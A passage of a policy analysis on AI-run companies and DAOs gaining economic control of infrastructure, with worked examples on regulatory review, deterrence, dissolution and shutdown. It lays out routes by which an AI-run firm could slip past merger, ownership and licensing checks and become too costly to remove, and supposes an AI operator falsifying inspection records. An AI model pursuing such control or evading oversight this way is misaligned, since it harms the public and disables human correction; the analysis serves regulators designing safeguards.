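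Filecoin's newest service charges $4.99 per terabyte a month. At that price, the storage in use in late 2025 would bring in about $75 million a year. Some customers pay through ordinary companies, so the payments recorded on the blockchain understate demand. But most of the gap between those payments and $75 million probably reflects storage that providers offer to earn new tokens. If token rewards fell too low, providers could switch off their machines, and an organisation with no other income could do little to keep them.

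Energy is the smallest of these activities so far. None of the seven networks in Syndica's revenue count generates or stores electricity. Daylight, an American start-up that plans to reward households for sharing power from their solar panels and batteries, raised $75 million in 2025, most of it as project finance rather than from tokens. DePIN Snacks expects more project finance of this kind. It concludes that paying for equipment with newly created tokens was too expensive, and that networks should instead use tokens to attract people who will lend stablecoins for construction. It also warns that lenders might want their money back before the equipment has paid for itself. If token networks come to rely on loans, an AI-run DAO with plenty of stablecoins could gain influence over them by lending.

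### CityDAO's land

CityDAO made the best-known land purchase by a DAO, a 40-acre parcel near Cody, Wyoming. It began in July 2021, on the day Wyoming's DAO law took effect, when the software engineer Scott Fitsimones asked on Twitter who wanted to buy land together. It raised $250,000 in its first month by selling membership tokens, and eventually more than $8 million from over 5,000 people (Rong and Mao, 2023, *Deep-Dive Into CityDAO*).

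The land cost only a small part of that. *CIP 3*, scofi.eth's proposal to buy it, allowed the DAO to spend up to $150,000 including taxes and fees, about half of its treasury at the time. That is at most $30 for each of the 5,000 members. The site is mountainous and its zoning allows only one or two buildings, according to *Parcel 0*, a CityDAO page for members. In November 2021 the members voted to use the land mainly for conservation and wildlife, although the DAO's stated aim was to build a city.

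People made all the important decisions. A core team of ten registered the DAO and bought the land. Eight of them had keys to the treasury, and any four could approve a payment, a threshold the DAO later raised to five. An elected council wrote a 25-page charter that created eleven working groups, which soon duplicated each other's work. The original keyholders apparently kept their keys throughout, so they could have blocked any payment the members had approved.

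CityDAO's tokens gave members votes and access but no legal share in the land or its income, partly because such a share might have counted as a security under American law. *CIP-112*, a later proposal by da3vid.eth, describes a separate company, Parcel Zero, LLC, as the holder of the land. An AI agent that had won every vote in CityDAO would still have needed that company to sign a sale or a lease.

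CityDAO told Wyoming legislators in June 2022 that it had about 6,500 members and a treasury of about $5 million (*Testimony before the 2022 Select Committee on Blockchain*, 2022). *The Dao of Trump's Freedom Cities*, a newsletter article, later reported that a hack had cost members up to $100,000 and that the DAO's website was down. It found only two real land projects resulting from Wyoming's law, although 800 organisations had registered under it by March 2023. CityDAO is good evidence that a DAO can buy land through a legal wrapper, but it had no power over infrastructure because its land was a mountainside with room for two buildings, and nobody relied on it.

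### What infrastructure costs

In November 2026 the power company LS Power agreed to buy six gas-fired power stations from NRG Energy for $4 billion. Enerdata's *LS Power plans to acquire six NRG Energy's US gas-fired power plants* (2026) gives their total capacity as about 4.9 GW, which works out at roughly $816 per kilowatt. *NRG to sell 4.9 GW of gas plants to LS Power* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the sale values one 1.2 GW plant in Texas at $1,400 per kilowatt, or about $1.7 billion. NRG is building new plants in the same state for just over $1,000 per kilowatt, so LS Power is paying extra for a plant that already works.

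Small plants can also be expensive. *TransAlta $1bn deal to acquire two Colorado gas power plants* (Mishra, 2026) reports a price of $1 billion for two plants with a combined capacity of 318 megawatts. This is more than $3,100 per kilowatt, almost four times the average in the NRG sale.

Large data centres for AI cost more than any of these. In 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint venture to build Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana, for about $27 billion. Meta kept only 20% of the venture, but it is managing construction and will rent the campus for its own computing. Meta can therefore decide how to use the campus without owning most of it.

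| Asset or income | Amount |
|---|---|
| Filecoin's paid storage on the blockchain, yearly rate | $0.06 million |
| Maximum budget for CityDAO's land | $0.15 million |
| Revenue of physical token networks, 2025 | $72 million |
| A 1.2 GW gas-fired power station in Texas | $1.7 billion |
| Six NRG power stations | $4 billion |
| A holding company with about 80% of Oncor, 2018 | $9.45 billion |
| Hyperion data centre campus | $27 billion |

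The token networks would need more than 23 years of their 2025 revenue to buy the Texas plant, even if running the networks cost nothing. Their tokens have a combined market value of $10 billion, but the networks could not sell them all for anything near that amount. If DAO treasuries hold about $5 billion in assets other than their own tokens, the world's DAOs would have to pool most of those assets to buy the six power stations.

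### Infrastructure that software already runs

Large batteries on power grids are probably the clearest case of software making commercial decisions about infrastructure. A battery earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, and in many markets the price changes every five minutes. A person could not easily revise bids that often, day and night. The 150-megawatt Hornsdale battery in South Australia belongs to Neoen, a French energy company, but Tesla's Autobidder software chooses when to offer its power to the market.

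Neoen has delegated the decisions but can take them back, since other companies sell similar software. But Tesla also supplied the batteries, so an assessor would want to know whether they work equally well with a competitor's software and how long switching would take. If switching takes an afternoon, Tesla influences the battery's daily income but doesn't have much control. Tesla is in a much stronger position if switching takes six months and the owner has loan payments to make in the meantime.

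The amount of equipment that could use such software is growing quickly. SEIA's *Energy Storage Market Outlook Q3 2026* (2026), from the American solar industry's trade association, reports that 10.3 GW of batteries began operating in the United States in the first half of 2026. They can store almost 31 GWh, enough to run at full power for about three hours. If one supplier's software scheduled a tenth of them, that supplier would direct about 1 GW, nearly as much as the $1.7 billion Texas plant, without buying any batteries. It could not withhold power for days, as the plant's owner could, but withholding it for three hours on a very hot evening might be enough to cause blackouts or raise prices.

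In 2018, Google gave an AI system direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes the AI chose new settings, and a separate control system checked them against safety limits before applying them. Human operators could switch the AI off at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. The AI's task was narrow, Google owned it, and operators could fall back on an ordinary control system, so it never came close to having economic control.

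These cases support the claim that an organisation can direct infrastructure without owning it, but the owners could still overrule or replace the software. Showing that software leads to lasting control would require further evidence, such as an owner that has lost the staff or records needed to change supplier. Fixed-rule programs can create the same dependence, but an AI agent could also renegotiate its own contract, recommend that the owner close its control room, or offer a discount in return for a longer term.

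### How long it would take to buy control

Tidegate, an invented AI-run company, starts with $50 million of its own money, or equity. It earns 15% a year after costs and reinvests everything. It wants to own $5 billion of infrastructure, somewhat more than the six NRG power stations. The number of years it needs is

n = ln(target ÷ starting money) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

To pay the whole price itself, Tidegate has to grow a hundredfold, which takes about 33 years. If lenders provide 80% of the price, it needs only $1 billion of equity and reaches that amount in about 21 years. If other investors also supply 49% of the equity, Tidegate could buy a 51% majority for $510 million after about 17 years.

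| Assumption | Years to $5 billion, no borrowing | Years to $1 billion, 80% borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million growing 15% a year | 33 | 21 |
| Growth of 10% a year | 48 | 31 |
| Growth of 25% a year | 21 | 13 |
| Starting with $4 million, like Quayside | 51 | 40 |
| Starting with $200 million | 23 | 12 |
| The price of the assets rises 3% a year | 42 | 27 |

The growth rate is the most doubtful assumption, because 15% a year for decades is exceptional. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, returned about 20% a year from 1965 to 2024, but the American stock market returned about 10%. An AI-run company would have one advantage, which is that it might have no owner who wanted dividends. If Tidegate had to pay out a third of its 15% return, it would grow at 10% and need another fifteen years to buy the assets without a loan.

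Borrowing would get Tidegate the assets 12 years sooner, but it adds a serious risk. At 7% interest, a $4 billion loan costs $280 million a year. If the assets earn 8% of their price each year, Tidegate has $120 million left after interest, a 12% return on its equity. If they earn only 5%, it is $30 million short. A 20% fall in the assets' value would wipe out its equity, and lenders might step in well before that. Few lenders would lend 80% of the price to a company with an untested AI manager, and any that did would probably demand a veto over major decisions, which could leave them in control of the assets.

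An operating contract avoids most of this. Suppose a city owns the $5 billion of assets and will pay a private company to run them for twenty years. It asks bidders for a $30 million guarantee against poor performance, which Tidegate could afford on its first day. The main obstacle would be Tidegate's lack of a record. AI agents have yet to run even a shop at a profit, and a sensible city would be unlikely to entrust its power supply to a company that had never run anything.

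Tidegate might get around this by buying an established operator. Companies that run other people's assets can be cheap because they own so little, and $20 million might buy one with twelve years of good results. The contract may let the city object when the operator changes hands, but that helps only if somebody at the city reads the notice and asks who will make the decisions. The number of years Tidegate needs depends much more on whether an asset owner will trust it than on interest rates.

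### What existing approvals would notice

Buying a power station usually requires regulatory approval as well as money. According to Enerdata, the NRG sale needs approvals that include those of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity in the United States, the federal merger authorities, and New York's utility regulator. The companies expect this to take until 2027. Howland (2026), in *FERC approves TransAlta, PowerTransitions gas-fired power plant deals*, reports that FERC also had to approve the Colorado purchase and the sale of a 1.2 GW plant in New York.

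Officials designed these checks for other purposes, such as protecting competition or keeping out hostile governments. An AI-run company could pass all of them without anyone asking whether a person was in charge. The table gives the main thresholds and likely answers, but each system has many exceptions.

| Check | Main threshold | Would it notice an AI manager? | Many small buyers acting together? | An operating contract? |
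|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger review | Deals above $133.9 million in 2026 | No | Only if they have the same parent | Rarely |
| EU merger review | Combined worldwide sales above €5 billion, and EU sales above €250 million for each of two companies | No | Yes, if they gain joint control | Yes, if lasting control passes |
| US foreign investment review | A foreign buyer; no minimum price | Only if officials ask | Yes | Yes, if it gives control |
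| Foreign investment review in EU countries | Set nationally; 10% of votes in critical infrastructure in Germany | Only if officials ask | Usually, if they coordinate their votes | Sometimes |
| US energy and telecoms approval | Power assets above $10 million; any transfer of control over a radio licence | Possibly | Only if officials treat them as a group | Often in telecoms, sometimes in energy |
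| EU energy and telecoms approval | Certification for electricity transmission companies; most telecoms companies only notify | Possibly | In energy, if they gain control | In energy, if it gives control |
| Ownership disclosure | 5% of votes in listed companies; more than 25% of private companies in the EU | No | Yes, if they have agreed to act together | No |

Merger review concerns competition, so it is most likely to be a problem for a buyer that already has similar assets, as Constellation did. Tidegate has no power stations, so it would not raise this concern. The EU's main test also depends on sales rather than price. If Tidegate had sales of only €40 million, it could buy a grid company for €5 billion without a review by the European Commission, although national authorities might still examine the purchase.

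EU merger law covers operating contracts better than American law does. It defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a business through "rights, contracts or any other means", so a long contract that hands over management could count as a merger if the companies are large enough. American merger filings mostly concern purchases of shares and assets, so a contract to run somebody else's grid would not normally need one.

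Foreign investment review uses the broadest definition of control but applies only to foreign buyers. The American committee that conducts it can examine informal agreements between investors, as well as long leases under which the tenant makes nearly all the business decisions. Notifying the committee is usually voluntary, but it is compulsory in some cases, including when an investor largely owned by a foreign government takes 25% of the votes in certain infrastructure businesses. The review would not cover an AI-run Delaware company with an American shareholder. It might cover a DAO with thousands of anonymous members, but officials would struggle to establish how many were foreign.

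Licensing rules come closest to testing who actually controls infrastructure. Under a test dating from 1963, the Federal Communications Commission looks beyond the name on a radio licence and asks who runs the daily operations, sets policy, hires and dismisses staff, pays the bills and receives the profits. An official who applied this test honestly to an AI-run phone company would soon discover the AI agent's role. But Wi-Fi needs no such licence, so a network of hotspots could grow quite large before the test applied. Many state utility regulators also consider whether the buyer of a utility has the managerial ability to run it, which would give them a good reason to ask about an AI manager.

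Disclosure rules work better for groups than for single managers. An investor with more than 5% of a listed company's votes must report it in the United States, and the EU sets a similar minimum standard. Thirteen buyers with 4% each would have 52%, and they would have to report as a group if they had agreed to act together. But if thirteen funds used copies of the same AI agent and had never exchanged a message, the copies might still buy the same shares and vote the same way because they reason alike. It is unclear whether that would count as acting together, and regulators would first have to find out that the agents were copies.

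Private companies can more easily conceal who controls them, especially in the United States. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed there from a new duty to report their real owners to the federal government. EU countries require companies to register anyone who owns more than 25%, and to name a senior manager if no such owner can be found. An AI-run company could satisfy this rule by naming its one human director, who might have no real say in the business.

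Software suppliers face the fewest checks. A port generally needs nobody's permission to license a program that schedules its cranes, even if it comes to depend heavily on that program. Finance is a partial exception, because since 2025 EU financial supervisors have been able to directly oversee technology companies that many banks and insurers depend on. In November 2025 they named nineteen such companies, including the largest cloud providers. A regulator responsible for ports or power grids could collect the same information from its operators, namely which suppliers could stop their service and how many operators use each one.

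## Working out whether it could be stopped

The sixth condition is that nobody can readily stop the organisation. If it controls physical infrastructure, a government with working courts almost certainly can, because officials can take over a power station whoever owns it. It is harder to do this without cutting off the people who rely on the station. Money on a blockchain is much harder to seize, and code on one is much harder to stop, although the people who run Ethereum once changed its record to undo a theft. Fines are less reliable than they look, because a company can't pay more than it has, and if it has no human managers, there is nobody to send to prison.

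| Means of stopping it | What it depends on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Money that a court can collect | A company with few assets loses little |
| Dissolution | A registered company, and a state willing to end it | The software can keep running |
| Freezing funds | A bank, exchange or stablecoin issuer that can block them | Ether and bitcoin have no issuer |
| Seizing physical assets | A court with power over the place where they are | Customers may lose the service |
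| Ending computing or model access | A provider that can identify the right account | Equipment that the agent runs may stop too |
| Changing the blockchain | Agreement among most of the people who run it | It almost never happens |

The first five measures could be used against Quayside Ltd, the hypothetical computing company. Quayside DAO has no registration to cancel and no bank account to freeze, but officials can switch off its servers if they find the building that houses them.

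### How Ethereum reversed a theft

The DAO, the venture fund that collapsed in 2016, is the best-known case of people changing a blockchain to undo what a DAO's contract had done. Christoph Jentzsch, a programmer at the German start-up Slock.it, wrote most of its code. The fund had no employees or directors, and its token holders were to vote on which ventures to back. It began selling tokens on 30 April 2016, and by 21 May it had ether worth more than $150 million from over 11,000 investors. At one point in May it held nearly 14% of all ether.

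An investor who wanted to leave could move her share into a separate fund. The DAO's contract wrongly sent the ether before reducing her recorded balance. On Ethereum, the recipient can be a smart contract, which runs its own code when money arrives. That code could immediately repeat the request, and The DAO's contract would pay again because the old balance was still on record. An investor with 100 ether whose request ran 30 times before the contract updated her balance would receive 3,000 ether.

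A paper in May listed weaknesses in the code and advised token holders not to fund anything until they were fixed. A programmer then pointed out the danger of repeated requests, and by 14 June developers had proposed fixes, which needed the members' approval. On 17 June an attacker used the flaw to take 3.6 million ether, worth about $50 million at the time and almost a third of the fund. Requiring a vote on every change protects a DAO from dishonest developers, but here it also prevented the code from being repaired in time.

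The attacker could not spend the money for 28 days, because The DAO's rules held it in the new fund. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety. Meanwhile, the people who used and ran Ethereum argued about what to do. Some thought the withdrawal was valid, even if unethical, because the code allowed it. Others wanted the money back.

Ethereum's developers released new network software that made one exception to the normal rules, moving the ether to a recovery contract from which The DAO's investors could withdraw it. Nobody could force the operators of Ethereum's computers to install this software, but most of them did, and the change took effect on 20 July 2016. A minority refused and continued with the old record, which still exists as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic. The attacker kept the stolen coins on that blockchain, though they were worth far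 less.

The rescue worked partly because the money could not be moved for four weeks, and partly because so many owners of ether had invested in The DAO. Those conditions are rare. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, most of it ether, from the exchange Bybit. Some people called for another reversal, but Ethereum's developers considered it impractical because the ether was already moving and reversing the transfers would have disrupted many legitimate transactions.

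An AI-run DAO would be an even less likely target for a reversal. The DAO's investors wanted their own money back, whereas an AI-run DAO might have earned its money from willing customers. Confiscating that money would require most of the network to agree that the AI-run DAO was dangerous. Marino and Juels note that nobody can halt transactions without controlling a majority of a blockchain's computers, which is hard. Even a successful reversal would return only tokens. If the AI-run DAO had already spent them on a warehouse, its legal wrapper would still own the warehouse, and a court would have to deal with it in the ordinary way.

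### The Tornado Cash sanctions

The US government tried another approach with Tornado Cash, a mixing service on Ethereum. It left the software alone and prohibited people from using it. In 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American sanctions, put Tornado Cash on its list of blocked parties. According to WorldECR (2025), OFAC said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had allegedly stolen.

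Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions. The sanctions law let OFAC block property in which a foreign party had an interest, so the case depended on whether a smart contract that nobody could change was property. A federal court in Texas ruled that it was. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains that the judge treated Tornado Cash as an entity and found that the DAO behind it had an interest in the contracts because they earned the DAO revenue. The judge also compared the contracts to vending machines, which make sales automatically but are still somebody's property.

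The users won on appeal on 26 November 2024, when the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the unchangeable contracts were not property under the sanctions law (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the court reasoned that nobody could own the contracts or exclude others from using them. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) adds that the court rejected the comparison with vending machines because a vending machine has an owner. Even the developers could no longer change, delete or restrict the contracts.

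The Treasury did not appeal. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2025) notified the trial court that it had taken Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. It argued that this gave the users everything they could win and ended the case. The users wanted a judgment that would stop OFAC from reimposing the sanctions, and in April the trial court gave them one, ruling the sanctions unlawful and barring the Treasury from enforcing them.

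Although the authorities could not block Tornado Cash's code, they could still sanction and prosecute the people who wrote it. DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*, from an industry lobby group, notes that the developer Roman Semenov stayed on the sanctions list after the software was removed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other charges. An AI-run organisation might have no developer who was still involved, or an agent might have written its code.

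The ruling is narrow. It interprets one sanctions law, and other federal appeal courts do not have to follow it. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* describes a filing in which the Treasury stressed that the ruling did not treat changeable contracts in the same way as unchangeable ones, and that the court never decided whether OFAC could sanction Tornado Cash as an entity. Many DAOs can change their contracts by a vote, and Wyoming requires a registered DAO LLC to keep them changeable. To benefit from the ruling, a DAO would have to give up the power to repair its own code, which is a serious sacrifice after what happened to The DAO. The ruling also does not protect an organisation's generator, which is plainly property because its owner can keep everyone else out.

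### Whether machine corporations would escape deterrence

Stopping an organisation after it has done harm is expensive, so the law mostly relies on deterrence. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that deterrence would fail for machine corporations (M-corps), their term for corporations run by AI with no person in real control. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI. They oppose legal personhood for AI in general and see M-corps as a way for AI systems to get much of it without anyone openly granting it.

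Their argument starts from the rights that companies have accumulated over several centuries, which in the United States include the right to spend money to influence elections. Hoel writes in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), a summary for general readers, that an AI running a company "inherits all those rights too". At least four American states prohibit AI personhood, but these bans would probably not apply, because an M-corp would legally be an ordinary company.

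Legal penalties would work less well against M-corps. Markovic (2026) sets out why in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. An M-corp that breaks the law faces a fine or dissolution at worst, so it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. The managers of a human-run competitor must also consider that one of them might go to prison. Dissolution is a weaker threat too, because software can be copied and the same AI can go on working through another company. Hoel and Aguirre conclude that M-corps look "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery".

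They also expect trouble with evidence. Corporate guilt often depends on what employees knew or intended, and an M-corp's intentions would be in its reasoning logs, which could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in formats that are harder for people to read. But a human executive leaves no written record of her thoughts. If an M-corp's logs were complete and readable, investigators could search them with AI and might prove intent more easily than they can now.

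It is uncertain how much difference prison makes. Executives seldom go to prison for their companies' offences, so in practice a human-run company may not face a much greater threat than an M-corp. But even a small chance of prison can frighten a person who would be willing to risk her employer's money.

Blycha and colleagues make the related point that AI systems do not yet have bodies or human-like feelings through which punishment could encourage them to obey the law. But a fine can work on an agent without feelings. An agent instructed to maximise profit should avoid a breach that loses money on average, and it may do so more consistently than an executive who is sure she won't be caught. *How to Count AIs* builds on this idea with human-owned "A-corps", which would give courts a lasting company to hold liable and a particular owner behind it. The disagreement is therefore partly about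 which companies would exist, because A-corps with wealthy, identifiable owners might respond well to fines, while M-corps with no owner and little money would not.

### When a fine deters

Weirside Energy, an invented AI-run company, sells power from a large battery. During a shortage it could break the market rules by withholding power to push up the price, which would gain it $10 million. The fine is $20 million. If p is the chance that Weirside is caught and has to pay, the fine deters when the expected payment exceeds the gain:

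p × $20 million > $10 million, so p > 50%

This assumes that Weirside can pay. Suppose it has only $2 million of its own and has already distributed the $10 million to its owner by the time the regulator acts. No one can then collect more than $2 million from the company. Even if Weirside were certain to be caught, the breach would leave the company and its owner $8 million better off, and raising the fine to $200 million would not change that. *From Slaves to Synths?* makes the same point about a self-driving car that is its own legal person, where damages would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. If the regulator freezes Weirside's accounts before the gain leaves, it can collect up to $12 million, and the fine deters the breach if the chance of being caught is above 83%.

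A capital requirement, a rule that a company must keep a minimum amount of its own money, fixes this. If Weirside must keep $20 million, the threshold returns to 50%. With $15 million it is 67%, and with $10 million or less the fine never deters, because losing everything would cost the company no more than it gains from the breach. But a careful small company would have to find the same $20 million, so a regulator would want to limit the rule to businesses that can do this much damage.

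Insurance is less straightforward. Insurers often cannot legally cover fines, so suppose the $20 million is compensation that Weirside owes its customers. Weirside pays the first $2 million and an insurer pays the other $18 million. The customers get their money, but Weirside still risks only $2 million. If its premium is the same whether or not it behaves, insurance does nothing to deter it. An insurer that checks the agent's instructions and trading records could deter it by adjusting the premium. With a 60% chance of a claim, the insurer would charge a company prepared to break the rules an extra $10.8 million (60% of $18 million). Weirside's own expected payment of $1.2 million would bring the cost of misbehaving to $12 million, which is more than the gain. As with Saltmarsh, this works only if the insurer can price the agent's risk accurately.

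An accountable human can change the result with much less money. This is an identifiable person with real power over the organisation and legal responsibility for what it does. Suppose Weirside has a manager who can veto the agent's trades. The breach would earn her a $500,000 bonus, but she would be personally liable up to her savings of $5 million. She has a financial reason to stop it if the chance of having to pay is above 10%, because she bears a large loss and receives only a small part of the gain. The possibility of prison would lower that threshold.

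Much depends on who this person is. If she owns Weirside and would keep the whole $10 million, money alone would not deter her, because her savings and the company's $2 million come to only $7 million. If she is a figurehead whom the agent never consults, her liability might compensate some victims but would not affect the agent's decisions. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have a person with real control, though they admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to fill the position in name only. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that Argentina's bill for "non-human corporations" requires both a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Even with unlimited liability, claimants could collect no more from the promoter than the promoter owns.

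The threat of closure can also deter. If Weirside expects future business worth $15 million and closure would end all of it, Weirside has $17 million at stake, including its own money, and the threshold is 59%. Copying the agent would weaken this threat if it could then resume the same business through another company. A trading program's loss might then fall from $15 million to almost nothing. Copying the software alone would not let Weirside resume its business, because it also needs its battery, site and grid connection.

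| Weirside's situation | What the decision-maker could lose | Chance of paying above which it is deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Has at least $20 million | $20m | 50% |
| Has $2 million, gain already distributed | $2m | Never deterred |
| Has $2 million, regulator freezes the gain | $12m | 83% |
| Must keep $15 million | $15m | 67% |
| Insured, premium ignores conduct | $2m | Never deterred |
| Insured, premium fully reflects conduct | $20m | 50% |
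| Manager with a veto, who would gain $0.5 million | $5m | 10% |
| Has $2 million and would lose $15 million of future business | $17m | 59% |

### Dissolving the company

The simplest reply to Hoel and Aguirre is that governments can abolish what they create. Alexander and Simon (2026) point out in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that the state must recognise a human being's rights, whereas a corporation exists only because a state has allowed it to. The state can therefore dissolve a corporation, with some discretion and according to law. Alexander and Simon conclude that AI-run corporations raise no special problem of this kind, because the power to dissolve them is already an off-switch.

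This is a good answer to the fear that an M-corp could claim a right to exist, but a less complete one to the practical problem. Dissolution ends a company's legal existence, after which its bank should close its accounts and nobody can safely sign a contract with it. But the agent can keep running on any server that somebody still pays for. A person also has to wind up the company, collect its assets and pay its debts. If some of those assets are tokens and only the agent has the private key, the liquidator may have a legal right to them but be unable to move them.

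Normally, only the state where a company is registered can dissolve it. If a Delaware company causes harm in Ohio, Ohio can fine it, seize its property in Ohio and bar it from doing business there, but dissolving it is normally up to Delaware. Delaware earns fees from such companies, so it may be slower to act. Nobody can dissolve a DAO that never registered, though a court can still make orders against it, as when one banned Ooki DAO from trading.

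*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* is mostly about a different case, future AI systems that the law might recognise as persons. Alexander and Simon distinguish a kill-switch, which destroys such a system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and saves its state so that somebody can restart it. They compare suspension to quarantine or pre-trial detention, which courts allow on weaker proof than a permanent punishment would need. The distinction is also useful for companies. Dissolution is hard to undo, so a court will want a strong case first. Freezing an account or appointing a temporary manager is reversible, and a judge can order it within days. Alexander and Simon concede that switching off an advanced AI system that resists may be difficult whatever the law says about its rights.

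### Taking over a service that people need

Courts already know how to remove the managers of an essential service while keeping it running. When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, a court-appointed administrator kept supplying about 1.5 million households until a competitor took them on a year later. In November 2022 an American federal court put an outside manager in charge of the water system in Jackson, Mississippi, after repeated failures there. Neither method requires the previous manager to have been human. But the new managers could rely on people who already knew the business, and an AI-run operator might have very few such people.

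Suppose Tidegate, the invented AI-run company, runs a city's water supply under a long contract, and officials find that it has falsified inspection records. They estimate that leaving it in charge for another year would cause $40 million of expected harm. Each day without a normal supply would cost the city $6 million, and a new operator would need 20 days to learn the system, so removing Tidegate would cost $120 million. The city would be better off keeping it, at least for that year. Tidegate could keep its position without threatening anyone or resisting a court order.

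Now suppose the city has the same legal powers but has also spent $3 million a year on a trained standby crew and its own up-to-date copies of the control software and maintenance records. The crew can take over in a day. Removing Tidegate would cost $6 million, so the city would do it, and Tidegate would have had a reason to keep honest records from the start.

Cutting off the agent's computing or its AI model is usually quicker than a court-ordered seizure of equipment, since a provider can close an account in minutes and reopen it if the decision was wrong. But the provider has to know which account to close, and it may hesitate to cut off a customer that runs a water system. If the operator runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) on its own servers, a provider can't cut off the model, but officials can disconnect the servers. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported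 in 2026 that some of their agents had worked around restrictions, so a plan for stopping an agent should not rely on the agent's cooperation.

The order of the steps in a shutdown matters more for infrastructure than for an online shop. If somebody closes the agent's account while it is running a pumping station in a storm, the pumps may stop or stay at their last setting while the water rises. Before anyone switches the agent off, people need to be at the controls, with a working connection that does not pass through the agent. A city will not know whether it can run the pumps without the agent until it has done so for a full day.

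## Choosing rules for organisations run by AI

Removing an AI-run organisation gets harder once people depend on it, so governments would do best to settle the rules before it has many customers. Bills in Delaware and Argentina would create companies designed for AI managers. Researchers have proposed other forms and safeguards, and several American states have passed laws about AI personhood or liability. Delaware's draft has drawn most of the criticism because it would shield owners from liability. In most other respects it is stricter than existing law for an ordinary company run by an AI agent, but owners could avoid the stricter rules by keeping the ordinary form. The draft would exclude banks but not power, water or ports.

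### Delaware's draft bill

The proposal began in the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, whose annual report (2025) described a subcommittee planning a trial of AI agents in corporate governance and a separate group, under Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, working out the structure. The result was the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June 2026 with no named sponsor. It would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC) and a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can relax some of its rules.

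An AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member, and an AI agent would manage it "without routine human supervision". The member could change the agent's abilities and training, read any of the company's records and dissolve the company. Only the member could sue in the company's name. An AIC that lost its member would dissolve, and one AIC could not own another, so neither of Bayern's methods for creating a company without human owners would work here.

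The member does not have to be a person, however, and during the trial it could not be one, because only an entity formed under Delaware law could apply and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. A person who wanted to try the idea would first have to form something like an LLC, which would own the AIC. An AI agent could run that LLC too. The member must name an individual who can act for it, but that individual doesn't have to supervise or understand the agent.

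A trial would go through these stages.

1. The applicant submits a test plan, a description of the risks, and a list of the state rules it wants to avoid. It proves that it has enough capital and swears that it can terminate the agent.
2. The Secretary of State or her designee has ten business days to check the application, consult the agencies whose rules it affects, and make a recommendation.
3. A committee has 30 days to decide and can normally take another 30. Its ten voting members include the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and two people with experience of AI. The Secretary of State chairs it and appoints two of the others. Nobody can appeal its decision.
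4. The applicant forms the AIC and can test it for up to 24 months.
5. At the end, it winds down the test and either meets its remaining obligations or finds somebody else to meet them.

Ten business days might be enough to review an agent that sells market research, but it is very little time for a utility regulator to examine an agent that would operate pumps.

The programme would last 30 months, so an AIC that registered after the first six months could not complete a 24-month test. If twenty AICs each ran for two years without a serious failure, they would have a clean record over 40 company-years. But companies with a 7% chance of a serious failure each year would still produce such a record about 5% of the time (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record would be even weaker evidence if several of the AICs used the same model. The trial could show whether AICs pay their bills and answer letters, but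 it would be far too short to show that one could safely run a dam.

### What the owner could lose

An AIC's debts would belong to the AIC alone, as with other companies with limited liability. Somebody injured by an ordinary company can sometimes argue that the owner is liable because the company was merely the owner's instrument or acted as the owner's agent. Under the draft, neither argument alone would make an AIC's member liable if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time.

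Even then, the member would be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or for a wilful violation of the law. The draft defines "wilful" broadly, to include cases where the member should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The member would also be liable if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. A separate clause preserves liability for the member's own conduct under other laws, so a member that carelessly picked an unsuitable agent might still have to pay.

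To be adequately capitalised, an AIC would have to be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time, and have enough capital for its kind of business. Its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it would need at least that amount in cash or similar assets. The draft doesn't give a figure for the minimum, although the figure matters more than almost anything else in it. A $5,000 minimum would give little protection to someone living near a chemical plant, while a $20 million minimum would keep out nearly every start-up.

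The draft is also unclear about whether an AIC's member must pay for a disaster. Suppose that Saltmarsh, the invented warehouse company, becomes an AIC with $10 million in assets and a minimum capital of $2 million. An ammonia leak then causes $50 million of damage. Under the liability shield, the victims can collect only the $10 million. But another section requires the member to add whatever capital the AIC needs to stay adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce this duty. To meet that standard again, Saltmarsh would need more than $52 million in assets, so its member would have to add at least $42 million.

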